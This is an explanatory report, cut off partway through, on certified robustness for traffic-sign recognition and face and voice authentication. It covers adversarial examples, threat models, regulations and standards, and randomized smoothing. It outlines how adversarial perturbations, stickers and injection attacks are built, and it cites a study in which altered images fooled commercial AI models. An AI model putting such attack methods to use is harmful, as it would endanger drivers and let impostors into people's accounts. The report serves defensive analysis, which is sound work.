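# Certified robustness for traffic-sign recognition and user authentication

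## How cars read signs, how devices recognise users, and what a robustness certificate promises

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit 50", or match a voice recording to a particular customer. Most such classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They do well on ordinary inputs, but someone who deliberately alters an input can often force a wrong answer, sometimes with a change too small for a person to notice. Certified robustness is the field of machine learning that tries to rule out such failures by proof. A certificate guarantees mathematically that, for a given input, no alteration within a stated limit changes the classifier's answer.

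Researchers have applied these proofs to traffic-sign recognition (TSR) and user authentication. TSR finds and identifies road signs in a vehicle's camera images. User authentication checks a person's face or voice before granting access to a phone, bank account or building. In both uses, the classifier is one step in a longer process, and an attacker may target any step.

### How a car reads a sign

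To recognise traffic signs, a car first scans the road ahead with a camera on the windscreen, near or behind the inside mirror (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). A detector then searches each frame for regions that contain a sign, and a classifier labels each region.

Older designs keep these two steps apart. The pipeline in *Rogue Signs* (2018) finds circles with a classical shape-finding algorithm, crops each one and passes it to a neural network, which determines whether it is a sign and, if so, which one. That network correctly labelled 98.5% of validation images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of sign photographs. Newer systems use neural networks for detection as well. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes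 two families of detectors, one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which are fast, and two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which are more accurate. The split between detection and classification matters for proofs because a certificate for the classifier alone assumes that the detector found the right part of the image.

Finally, the car shows the result on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display, and some cars also react to the sign without waiting for the driver. The timing of the display depends on the sign. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a new speed limit appeared only once the car was halfway past the sign, since the limit applies from there on, while a stop sign appeared before the car reached it. They also found direct evidence of sign-reading cameras at at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

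### How a device recognises a user

Authentication begins with enrolment. The user looks into a camera or speaks a few sentences, and a neural network turns the recording into an embedding, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. The network has been trained to place recordings of the same person close together and recordings of different people far apart. The system stores the embedding, or a combination of several, as the user's template.

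At each login, the network computes a fresh embedding, and the system compares it with the template to get a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The system accepts the user if the score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, it accepts a score of 0.71 and rejects one of 0.55. If the operator raises the threshold, the system has a lower false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts, but it also rejects more legitimate users.

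All of this describes verification, in which the user claims an identity and the system checks that claim. In identification, the user makes no claim, and the system has to work out which enrolled person, if any, the input belongs to. False matches are more likely in identification because the system compares each input with many templates. If the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and the system compares a stranger with 10,000 templates, the chance of at least one false match is about 63%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The two tasks also need different guarantees, because the answer to protect is a name in identification and, in verification, a yes or no that flips when the score crosses the threshold.

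### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In the notation of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the attacker takes an image x of class y and adds a change δ, usually of limited size, so that the classifier f returns f(x + δ) ≠ y. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

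Finding δ takes no special ingenuity. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains the usual method, which resembles training the network but is used to make it fail. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and uses calculus to find how to change every pixel so that the loss rises fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims the total change if it exceeds the allowed size, and repeats, perhaps a thousand times.

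Such changes can also be made to physical objects. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an attack in which printed spectacle frames caused face recognition systems to miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else, and another in which black and white stickers caused a road-sign classifier to misclassify signs. Physical attacks are harder to build because they have to keep working as distance, angle and light change.

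Any claim that a system resists attack depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can change, knows and wants. In sign recognition, a hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, while an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that is not there. At a login, the attacker usually wants to pass as somebody else. Someone with a sticker can change part of a sign's surface but cannot alter the image once the camera has captured it. An impostor may hold a photograph or mask up to the sensor, which is a presentation attack, or feed a false image into the system behind the sensor, which is an injection attack and gives control of every pixel.

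NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. White-box attackers know it completely, black-box attackers know little or nothing about it and can at most query it, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. Wang and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker in their car tests because manufacturers keep their software closed. Such an attacker designs a sticker or poster against publicly available sign detectors and hopes that it also works on the car.

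Keeping a model secret protects it less than one might expect. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using techniques known for over a decade and only publicly available image models. They then showed the pictures to commercial systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. In hundreds of attempts to make a system mistake one person for another or let a prohibited image through, they succeeded 22% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

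### Measuring the size of a change

The remaining part of a threat model is the limit on how much the input may change, which must be a number for use in proofs. The change is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance extended to thousands of dimensions.

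Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. With red, green and blue for each pixel it consists of 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright) in 255 steps. Three alterations show how the norms differ:

| Alteration | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Shift every value by 8 steps of 255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1 | 1.73 |
| Turn a black 8 by 8 square white | 1 | 13.9 |

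The first alteration is a faint haze over the whole picture, and the second is a single bright dot. Their ℓ2 norms are nearly equal, but the dot's ℓ∞ norm is about 32 times larger. The square covers a sixteenth of the image, as a small sticker might, and its ℓ2 norm is eight times that of the haze.

A limit in one norm implies a limit in the other, but a weak one. If no change of ℓ2 size up to 1 can fool a classifier on this image, then no uniform shift of up to 1/√3,072, or about 4.6 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, can fool it either.

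### What a certificate guarantees

Write F for the classifier, x for an input and r for a distance. A certificate for x at radius r is a proof that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, F(x′) = F(x).

The double bars stand for the chosen norm. The certified radius is the largest r for which the proof goes through, which may be smaller than the largest r for which the statement is true. *When to Trust AI* (2023) gives an example in which a photograph of a traffic sign was proved safe against changes of up to 1.463 in ℓ2 distance, while the best upper bound on the true safe distance was about 3. The true safe distance could have been anywhere between those two numbers, and more computing time would have narrowed the gap. Most practical methods are one-sided in this way, because a successful proof guarantees safety but a failed one leaves open whether there is an adversarial example nearby.

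A certificate can also cover a set of changes other than a ball around x. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena and Verma, 2026) uses a certificate that covers any adversarial patch that fits inside one mask of fixed size, whatever the attacker prints on it. Such a patch can have a very large ℓ2 norm.

The formula has two limits. It applies to one input at a time, so a certificate covers a single answer rather than the whole classifier. It also doesn't include the true label, so a classifier that always answers "stop" satisfies it for every image and every radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies for a stated set of changes. They report it alongside clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs classified correctly, which it can never exceed.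 A certified accuracy is meaningful only when its radius and norm are given. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports both accuracies for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the best model had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49%. At a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

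### Training, testing and checking in use

"Certified defence" can mean three different things, which Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, take care to separate.

In certified training, the developer builds the proof method, or something that makes the proof easier, into the training objective so that a prover can certify the finished network's answers. This training guarantees nothing by itself, but it helps later proofs succeed quickly. Without it, proofs can take prohibitively long. Mangal and colleagues cite results from a 2021 competition in which leading methods needed up to five minutes per image on a small network that had not been trained to make proofs easier.

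The second use is to measure certified accuracy after training, by running the prover over a held-out test set. If images of different classes lie at least 2r apart, as Mangal and colleagues assume, no attacker who stays within radius r can push accuracy on those inputs below this figure. For new inputs, the figure is a statistical estimate, reliable only as long as inputs from the road or from login attempts resemble the test set.

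Checking each input in use is more demanding. The car receives a picture that an attacker may already have changed, and it has no access to the original. The check still works because distance is symmetric. The prover tries to show that the model gives the same answer for every picture within distance r of the one received. If it succeeds, and the attacker changed the original by no more than r, then the original is one of those pictures and the attack did not change the answer. The answer may still be wrong if the model would have misread the original too. If the proof fails, the model abstains, or declines to answer.

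An attacker can deliberately cause a model to abstain. A phone can then ask for a PIN, but a car approaching a junction has no fallback that simple. The car also has far less time, which rules out the slower methods of proof. A high certified accuracy in a publication therefore does not show whether the same model could run such a check on the road.

### The case for proof over testing

The obvious alternative to a proof is to try every available attack on the model and see whether any succeeds. This approach has worked poorly for more than a decade. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

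Careless testing explains only part of that record. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had been tested against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. They circumvented all thirteen with simpler attacks than the defenders had tried, in most cases reducing the defended model's accuracy to that of an undefended one. One defence replaced a standard component of the network with one that made the network's output jump erratically, which destroyed the slope information that attackers usually follow. This made adversarial examples harder to find by the usual method but did not remove them.

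Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robustness, which a better attack could lower, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds against every attack within the stated set, including future ones. Testing every possible image to close the gap is infeasible, because the 32 by 32 image above has roughly 10 to the power 3,780 versions in which every value is within 8 steps of the original.

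Better attacks are also becoming easier to produce. Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. By March 2025, the best language-model agent that Carlini and colleagues tested could attack 21% of the real-world defence implementations in their benchmark unaided, and models have become far stronger since. A valid proof holds regardless of the attacker's skill, whether the attacker is a person or a machine.

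How much this is worth in practice is disputed, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go as far as to warn of "security theater". But the argument for proof has most force where somebody wants the system to fail, failure is expensive, and nobody reviews the individual decision. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) makes the first condition explicit: adversarial attacks matter only in the presence of an adversary, though in safety-critical uses they can then be catastrophic. (It also doubts that formal guarantees would add much to a product's official approval.)

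Attackers clearly have a motive to fool authentication systems. NIST reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, made to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. These attempts are strong evidence of motive, but the impostors wore masks or presented deepfakes and other people's pictures, so there is little evidence here that a small-norm certificate would have stopped them. The motive for attacking road-sign recognition is more speculative. The prominent real-world cases that NIST discusses involve face recognition, phishing pages and malware, and the sign attacks it describes are researchers' demonstrations.

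An authentication error can empty a user's account, and a sign-recognition error can make a car brake for a sign that does not exist or miss a 25 mph limit outside a school. The two uses differ most in human review. A login typically completes with nobody watching, while in most cars a driver can still see the real sign and overrule the display. A proof of robustness for sign recognition therefore matters more as the car does more of the driving on its own.

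## What rules and standards require of vehicles and authentication systems

None of the main EU, UN or US rules now in force for sign recognition or user authentication sets a certified radius or any other numerical requirement for how well a classifier must resist adversarial examples. The vehicle rules set numerical requirements for reading intact signs and leave deliberate attacks to the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Authentication schemes come closer to setting a robustness requirement because they limit the share of masks, photographs and other fakes that a system may accept in a laboratory test, but the result covers only the attacks the laboratory tried.

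The texts also differ in legal force. A manufacturer cannot sell a new type of car in the EU until a national authority has approved it under the EU's vehicle rules, which incorporate many UN regulations. ISO standards and industry certification schemes are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

### Reading speed signs in the EU

Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required intelligent speed assistance in new vehicle types since July 2022 and in every new vehicle since July 2024. A car with this system shows the current speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car's speed down. The driver can override the system or switch it off, though it comes back on the next time the car starts. The European Commission describes it as an assisting function that leaves the driver in full control of the speed.

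The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the detailed tests. In one, the laboratory working for the approval authority picks at least three signs that show a speed limit in figures, some printed and some electronic, and places them where the car's map data does not list them. The car drives past each sign faster than the sign allows, in good visibility and with a clear view of it for at least a second. It passes if it displays the right limit for every sign within 2.0 seconds of going by. A similar test covers signs that imply a limit without stating one, such as those that end an earlier restriction. For the remaining signs in the official catalogue, the manufacturer only has to supply documents.

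The next test is a 400 km drive on public roads. Town streets, country roads and motorways each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of it is in darkness. The car must show the correct speed limit for 90% of the total distance and for 80% of the distance on each type of road, and it may use map data as well as its camera. A car can therefore pass after showing the wrong limit for 40 km. Because the score is based on distance, a misread sign lowers it in proportion to the length of road the sign governs. A wrong limit along 500 metres outside a school lowers the score by 0.125 percentage points. Certified accuracy instead gives every test image the same weight.

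All three tests use signs in good condition. The regulation excludes signs with significant damage that materially affects how they look, such as vandalism, fading, bending or cracking, and signs partly covered by foliage, snow or dirt. A car that misreads every sign with a sticker on it could therefore still win approval. A sign altered too faintly for a driver to notice arguably still meets the regulation's conditions, so the car would have to read it correctly, but testers have no reason to put one up.

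The test also does not cover stop signs, a common target in published attacks, because the catalogue contains only signs that affect the speed limit. The only provision aimed at people acting in bad faith requires the manufacturer either to explain to the laboratory, in confidence, how it protects the system against simple unauthorised modification, or to provide a second way to check that the system works.

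A certified classifier that abstains when it cannot prove its answer would fit these rules awkwardly, because the distance score gives credit only for road on which the car has the right limit. Unless the map fills the gap, each abstention presumably uses up part of the 10% allowance, just as an error would. A manufacturer thus has no incentive under this test to prefer a classifier that abstains over one that guesses well. The rules do provide for uncertainty in what the driver sees. The car must show a dedicated signal when it has no speed limit available for certain listed reasons, and it must put a question mark beside any assumed limit it displays.

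### Cybersecurity approval for vehicles

Another rule, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers deliberate attacks. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules for much of the world. A manufacturer first obtains a certificate, valid for at most three years, that it has a working system for managing cyber risks from development until the last car of the type is off the road. This certificate is administrative and involves no mathematical proof.

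For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer then carries out an "exhaustive risk assessment", puts proportionate protections in place and tests whether they work. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. It must refuse approval if the assessment left out a listed threat or if the manufacturer's testing was not "appropriate and sufficient". After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether the protections still work.

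The list of threats has dozens of entries, mostly about software, networks and cryptographic keys. Two are close to sign recognition: interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor. The list includes neither altered road signs nor attacks on machine-learning models. The protections it recommends for the two entries don't suit these attacks either. They are security controls on remotely accessible systems for the first entry and measures against unauthorised access for the second, but someone can put a sticker on a road sign without gaining access to anything in the car.

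Whether Regulation 155 covers altered signs is debatable. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker does not clearly count as a cyber threat. But the manufacturer must consider "any other relevant risk" besides those listed. Researchers have published attacks on sign recognition for years, so a manufacturer whose car acts on signs by itself would struggle to argue that the risk is irrelevant. That argument is easier to make for a car that only displays the speed limit to the driver.

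If a manufacturer does include altered signs in its assessment, it could present certified accuracy as part of the testing, but the regulation sets no minimum for the authority to judge the result against. An authority could adopt a minimum certified accuracy in its own assessment methods without any amendment to the regulation. Before granting its first approval, each national authority uploads these methods to a database that the others can read and comment on, with enough detail to show which minimum performance levels it applies.

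One listed protection against falsifying a vehicle's driving data, comparing data from different sources, may help more than a certificate would. A car that checks its camera's reading against a map uses the same method, so an attacker has to defeat both.

The threat list does not appear likely to be updated soon. The Council of the European Union listed more than ninety UN regulations due for amendment in June 2026, mostly to prepare them for automated vehicles, and Regulation 155 was not among them.

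### Rules for automated driving

The UN rules for self-driving cars are not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum approved them in June 2026, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July 2026, they become UN Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of the countries party to the underlying treaty object within six months. That period ends at the end of January 2027, consistent with the January start that a UNECE official predicted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

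The new regulation covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some lighter vehicles. According to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This makes it very different from the speed-sign test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Here the manufacturer must show that the system "poses no unreasonable risk", as CTV News quotes UNECE, and that its testing was credible.

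A certificate would fit into a safety case more easily than into any of the tests above. A manufacturer might argue, for example, that the car will not mistake a stop sign for another sign because its classifier has a certified accuracy of 90% against any patch up to a given size and because the car combines many frames with map data. The proof would support one step of that argument. The manufacturer would still have to defend the surrounding assumptions, including that attackers use patches no larger than that size, that the detector finds the sign, and that the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive. An assessor may reasonably find those assumptions harder to accept than the mathematics. The safety-case approach also does not require a proof, so a manufacturer could offer test results instead.

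Much will depend on how authorities interpret the text. The guidance document was still a draft in spring 2026, with a revision due for a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). An earlier proposal for it, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers report any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, in line with Regulation 155 where it applies. Such wording again raises the question of whether a sticker on a sign is a cyber threat to an electronic component.

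The EU already has similar type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission judged that performance requirements and tests were not enough for systems this complex, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime.

The United States does not take part in the UN approval scheme but belongs to a parallel agreement, under which the same forum drafted a matching global regulation. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists the draft's requirements, which cover the driving task itself, interaction with users, the manufacturer's safety management and test environment, a valid safety case, and monitoring after deployment. Countries in this agreement are expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of such a regulation,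 but they may decline if they explain why. American manufacturers therefore have no duty under the regulation until the US makes its own rules.

### ISO standards for vehicles and neural networks

Manufacturers take much of the detail of such arguments from ISO standards. UNECE lists an earlier edition of ISO 21448, along with standards on functional safety and automotive cybersecurity, as an example of what approval staff should know about risk assessment. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as a camera being unable to read a sign against low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore applies when a car misreads a dirty sign but not when an attacker's sticker causes the same misreading, even though the classifier fails in much the same way in both cases.

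ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It gives guidance on setting safety requirements for components trained on data, managing that data, and arguing that the remaining errors are tolerable, but it does not prescribe a certified radius.

The standard closest to the subject is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Formal methods mathematically prove that a system has a stated property. For example, a developer might state that a sign classifier's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 8/255 of its range, choose a method capable of proving this, and report for which inputs the proof succeeds. The standard provides a procedure and a common vocabulary for this work, but does not specify how large the change should be or for what share of inputs the proof should succeed. Two suppliers could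 both follow it and report robustness to changes that differ in size by a factor of ten.

### Why false match rates ignore attackers

Authentication rules contain numerical security limits, the best known of which is the limit on false matches. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 means that a stranger who makes no effort to imitate the user, which standards call a zero-effort impostor attempt, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in. It does not measure the chance that a deliberate attacker gets in.

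Write s(x, t) for the similarity score between an input x and a user's template t, and τ for the threshold above which the system accepts. The false match rate is

Pr[s(x, t) ≥ τ], with x an unaltered recording of a random stranger.

An attacker who can change the input by up to r succeeds if

s(x + δ, t) ≥ τ for at least one change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The first expression is an average over people who happen to come along, and the second depends on the best change an attacker can find, so you can infer almost nothing about one from the other. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a stranger's photograph scores 0.2 against the victim's template. The test counts this as a correct rejection whether a barely visible alteration would raise the score to 0.7 or no alteration of that size could raise it above 0.3. Two systems can therefore have identical false match rates and differ completely in how well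 they resist such alterations. Adding more strangers to the test makes the estimated false match rate more precise but still doesn't measure that resistance.

The bodies that set the limits acknowledge this. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) permit only limited use of biometrics, partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, attaches a similar warning to its own limit in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). To address the second expression, a certificate would have to prove that the score of an impostor's input stays below the threshold for every permitted change. Neither body requires such a proof, and both instead add a separate test with fakes.

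### Limits on accepted fakes

ISO/IEC 30107-3 supplies the method for that test. A tester presents fakes of an enrolled user to the sensor and records how often the whole system accepts them. This rate, called the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is calculated separately for each "species" of fake, meaning a class of fakes made by the same production method. Printed photographs might be one species and silicone masks another. With a single combined rate, a good average could hide the weakness of a system that stops every photograph but accepts half the masks. The standard leaves the pass mark to whoever uses it.

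The FIDO Alliance has set such pass marks for two voluntary certification schemes. Its component scheme covers sensors and matching software built into devices such as phones. Its face-verification scheme covers remote identity checks, in which a user takes a selfie and the system compares it with the photo on an identity document. The limits are listed below, with those in the US guidelines for comparison.

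| Scheme and level | False accepts, at most | False rejections, at most | Accepted fakes, at most | People in the accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component, Level 1 | 1% | 7% | 15% per species | 25 |
| Component, Level 1+ | 0.01% | 5% | 15% per species | 245 |
| Component, Level 2 | 1% | 7% | 7% per species | 25 |
| Component, Level 2+ | 0.01% | 5% | 7% per species | 245 |
| Face verification, Level 1 | 1% | 7% | 7% per species, 4% overall | 25 |
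| Face verification, Level 2 | 0.033% | 7%, or 5% if the photograph comes from the document's chip | 7% per species, 4% overall | 100 |
| US federal guidelines | 0.01% | 5% (recommended) | 7% (recommended) | not fixed |

FIDO's limits on false accepts and false rejections apply to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, so a product's measured rates must be somewhat below the limits. One passage of the FIDO document assigns the strict 0.01% limit to Levels 2 and 2+, whereas its summary table assigns it to Levels 1+ and 2+. The table is more plausible because 25 people make only 300 different pairs, too few to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000, while 245 people make 29,890. At the levels tested with 25 people, the vendor must instead submit its own test data showing a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, and the laboratory checks whether its own results are consistent with that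 claim.

The laboratory tests fakes using 15 people and 14 species of fake, six from an easier category (Level A) and eight from a more demanding one (Level B). It counts an attack as successful only if the system accepts the fake. Failure to capture a usable image does not count against the product, since some systems react to fakes this way. The vendor must use the same threshold in every test. Otherwise it could set a strict threshold for the tests with fakes and a lenient one for the tests with genuine users.

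The limits on how often a fake may pass look generous next to the limits on false matches. If a fake passes 7% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 52% chance of getting in at least once. A stranger who tries ten times with their own face, against a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, has about a 0.1% chance. Real attempts with the same mask are not independent, so the first figure is only a rough guide, but the gap is large enough to show why limits on repeated attempts matter. FIDO's face-verification scheme allows the user at most five tries.

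A third set of limits comes from Google, which sorts the biometric sensors of Android phones into three classes. A sensor's class depends largely on how often fakes get through and how securely the phone handles the data, and it determines what the sensor may unlock. For example, a weak face sensor may be enough to unlock the phone, while a banking app requires a sensor of the strongest class. Here too, testers measure how often fakes get through by using fakes they have made, and no class depends on a proof.

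None of these schemes gives credit for a certificate. A laboratory cannot replace tests using masks and photographs with a proof that small pixel changes do not alter the classifier's output. This is probably right for now, because a mask changes the image far more than most proofs allow, and a well-made mask succeeds by resembling the victim, and resemblance is what the classifier is supposed to detect. But the tests also do not address the kinds of attack that certificates do cover. A vendor could reach the highest FIDO level with a network that specially printed spectacle frames defeat, if such frames were not among the 14 species tested.

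### What the US guidelines add

The US guidelines apply to the online services of federal agencies, and other organisations can adopt them. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for assessing services against the current version, as Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports. The guidelines require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, including by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. They recommend, but do not require, limits of 5% on false rejections and 7% on accepted fakes. They require attack detection for faces and recommend it for fingerprints and irises.

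NIST is strictest about voice, which it forbids for biometric comparison however accurate the system is. A login that follows NIST's guidelines therefore cannot use a certified speaker-recognition model, even one with a flawless certificate. Banks and call centres that the guidelines don't cover can still use one.

For the kinds of biometrics they permit, the guidelines rely heavily on safeguards outside the classifier. A face or fingerprint may only be used together with a physical device the user has, and the service must always offer an alternative without biometrics. After five consecutive failed attempts, or ten if the system has attack detection that meets the requirements, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with attack detection, it must disable biometric login. An attacker who steals a phone and builds a good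 mask may still succeed, but one who has only the mask cannot log in. These safeguards do not depend on how the fake was made, and in that respect they resemble a certificate more than the laboratory tests do.

Standards are least developed for injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the sensor. NIST recommends that services check the integrity of the sensor and its device. If the comparison happens on a central server, the service must authenticate the sensor or device before the user's face is captured, and must protect the connection. The FIDO Alliance requires vendors of face verification to document their protections, but the laboratory only verifies the documentation. Future drafts may add attacks carried out by the laboratory. An international standard for detecting injected images, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric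 injection attack detection standardization developments*.

An attacker who injects a digital image can make exactly the small pixel changes that certificates cover, but the same attacker can more easily inject a real or synthetic video of the victim. The classifier would match that video to the victim's template, which is the correct result for its task, so a certificate would not prevent the attack. The documents therefore concentrate on authenticating sensors and on challenges that are hard to fake at short notice, such as projecting colours onto the user's face in a random order.

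### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only major law here that names adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err, which the article also calls "adversarial examples". The article specifies no radius, norm or success rate, and "where appropriate" is open to interpretation. A certificate is still clearly relevant to these requirements, and a provider could cite one in its technical documentation.

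Article 15 has much less effect on sign recognition and logins than one would expect. Most of the Act does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, which are covered by Section B of its first annex. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts future rules under the vehicle regulations. Article 15 could therefore apply to sign recognition through a revised vehicle rule, but manufacturers do not have to comply with it now, and the Act's general deadlines will not change that.

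Most login systems are exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements for a different reason. The Act lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Phones and banks normally use this kind of one-to-one verification to check a face or voice. Even an office door system that identifies an employee from among everyone enrolled is probably not "remote" in the Act's sense, as long as the employee deliberately steps up to the camera. The exclusion follows from the Act's concern with surveillance, but it is a little strange from a security point of view, because an attacker has more to gain from impersonating a bank customer than from fooling most other classifiers.

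An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Providers have a reason to prepare evidence for Article 15 before then, but authorities cannot yet enforce it.

### Requirements compared

| Requirement | What it measures | Who or what plays the attacker | Would a certificate count as evidence? |
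|---|---|---|---|
| EU speed-sign tests | Correct speed limit for intact signs and over a 400 km drive | Nobody | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | Whether the manufacturer has assessed, reduced and tested cyber risks | Testers from the manufacturer and the authority | Possibly, if the risk assessment includes altered signs |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Whether a safety case shows that no unreasonable risk remains | Whatever attacks the safety case includes | Probably, for one step of the argument |
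| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault | Nobody, since cyber threats are out of scope | Only indirectly, for natural variation in signs |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Whether errors of AI components are tolerable | Left to the manufacturer's analysis | Possibly, as supporting evidence |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Whether a formal method proves a stated robustness property | Every change within the chosen set | Yes, but with no pass mark |
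| False match limits for logins | How often the system accepts a stranger | Nobody, since strangers present their own faces | No |
| Limits on accepted fakes (ISO/IEC 30107-3, FIDO, Android, US guidelines) | How often the system accepts a fake of an enrolled user | Laboratory staff with a fixed range of fakes | No |
| Injection rules for logins | Integrity of the sensor and connection, or documentation of protections | Nobody so far in FIDO's scheme | At most as a supplement |
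| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Whether a high-risk system has suitable protections | Not specified | Probably, but the article does not apply directly to type-approved cars or one-to-one logins |

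## How a classifier's robustness is proved

A certificate covers too many images to test them all, so each method of proof uses a shortcut. Randomized smoothing uses a statistical estimate, and bound propagation uses arithmetic on ranges of values. Lipschitz certificates use a limit on how steeply the network's scores can change, and double masking uses a few hundred partly covered copies of the image. These methods protect against different changes, and they require anywhere from one run of the model per decision to more than 100,000.

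### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, the base model, into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, the system makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel value and runs f on each copy. The answer is the class that comes up most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + ε) = c], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here ε is the noise, and each of its entries is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise.

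Suppose f returns one class with probability at least p on such noisy copies, and p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns that class for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25 and p at least 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If p were only 0.9, R would be about 0.32.

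The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, so a change of size 0.58 barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The proof bounds the effect of such a change by considering the worst possible base model. Suppose f answers "stop" on a share p = 99% of the cloud around x, and an attacker changes the image by δ, which shifts the whole cloud. The 1% where f fails does the most damage if it lies where the shift raises the probability by the largest factor, which is the region farthest out in the direction of δ. The worst base model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Because the cloud is symmetric about its centre, more than half of it stays on the "stop" side as long as δ is shorter than that distance. In the example, a change of size 0.4 leaves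 "stop" with at least about 77% of the votes. At 0.58 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and the proof can no longer guarantee that "stop" wins.

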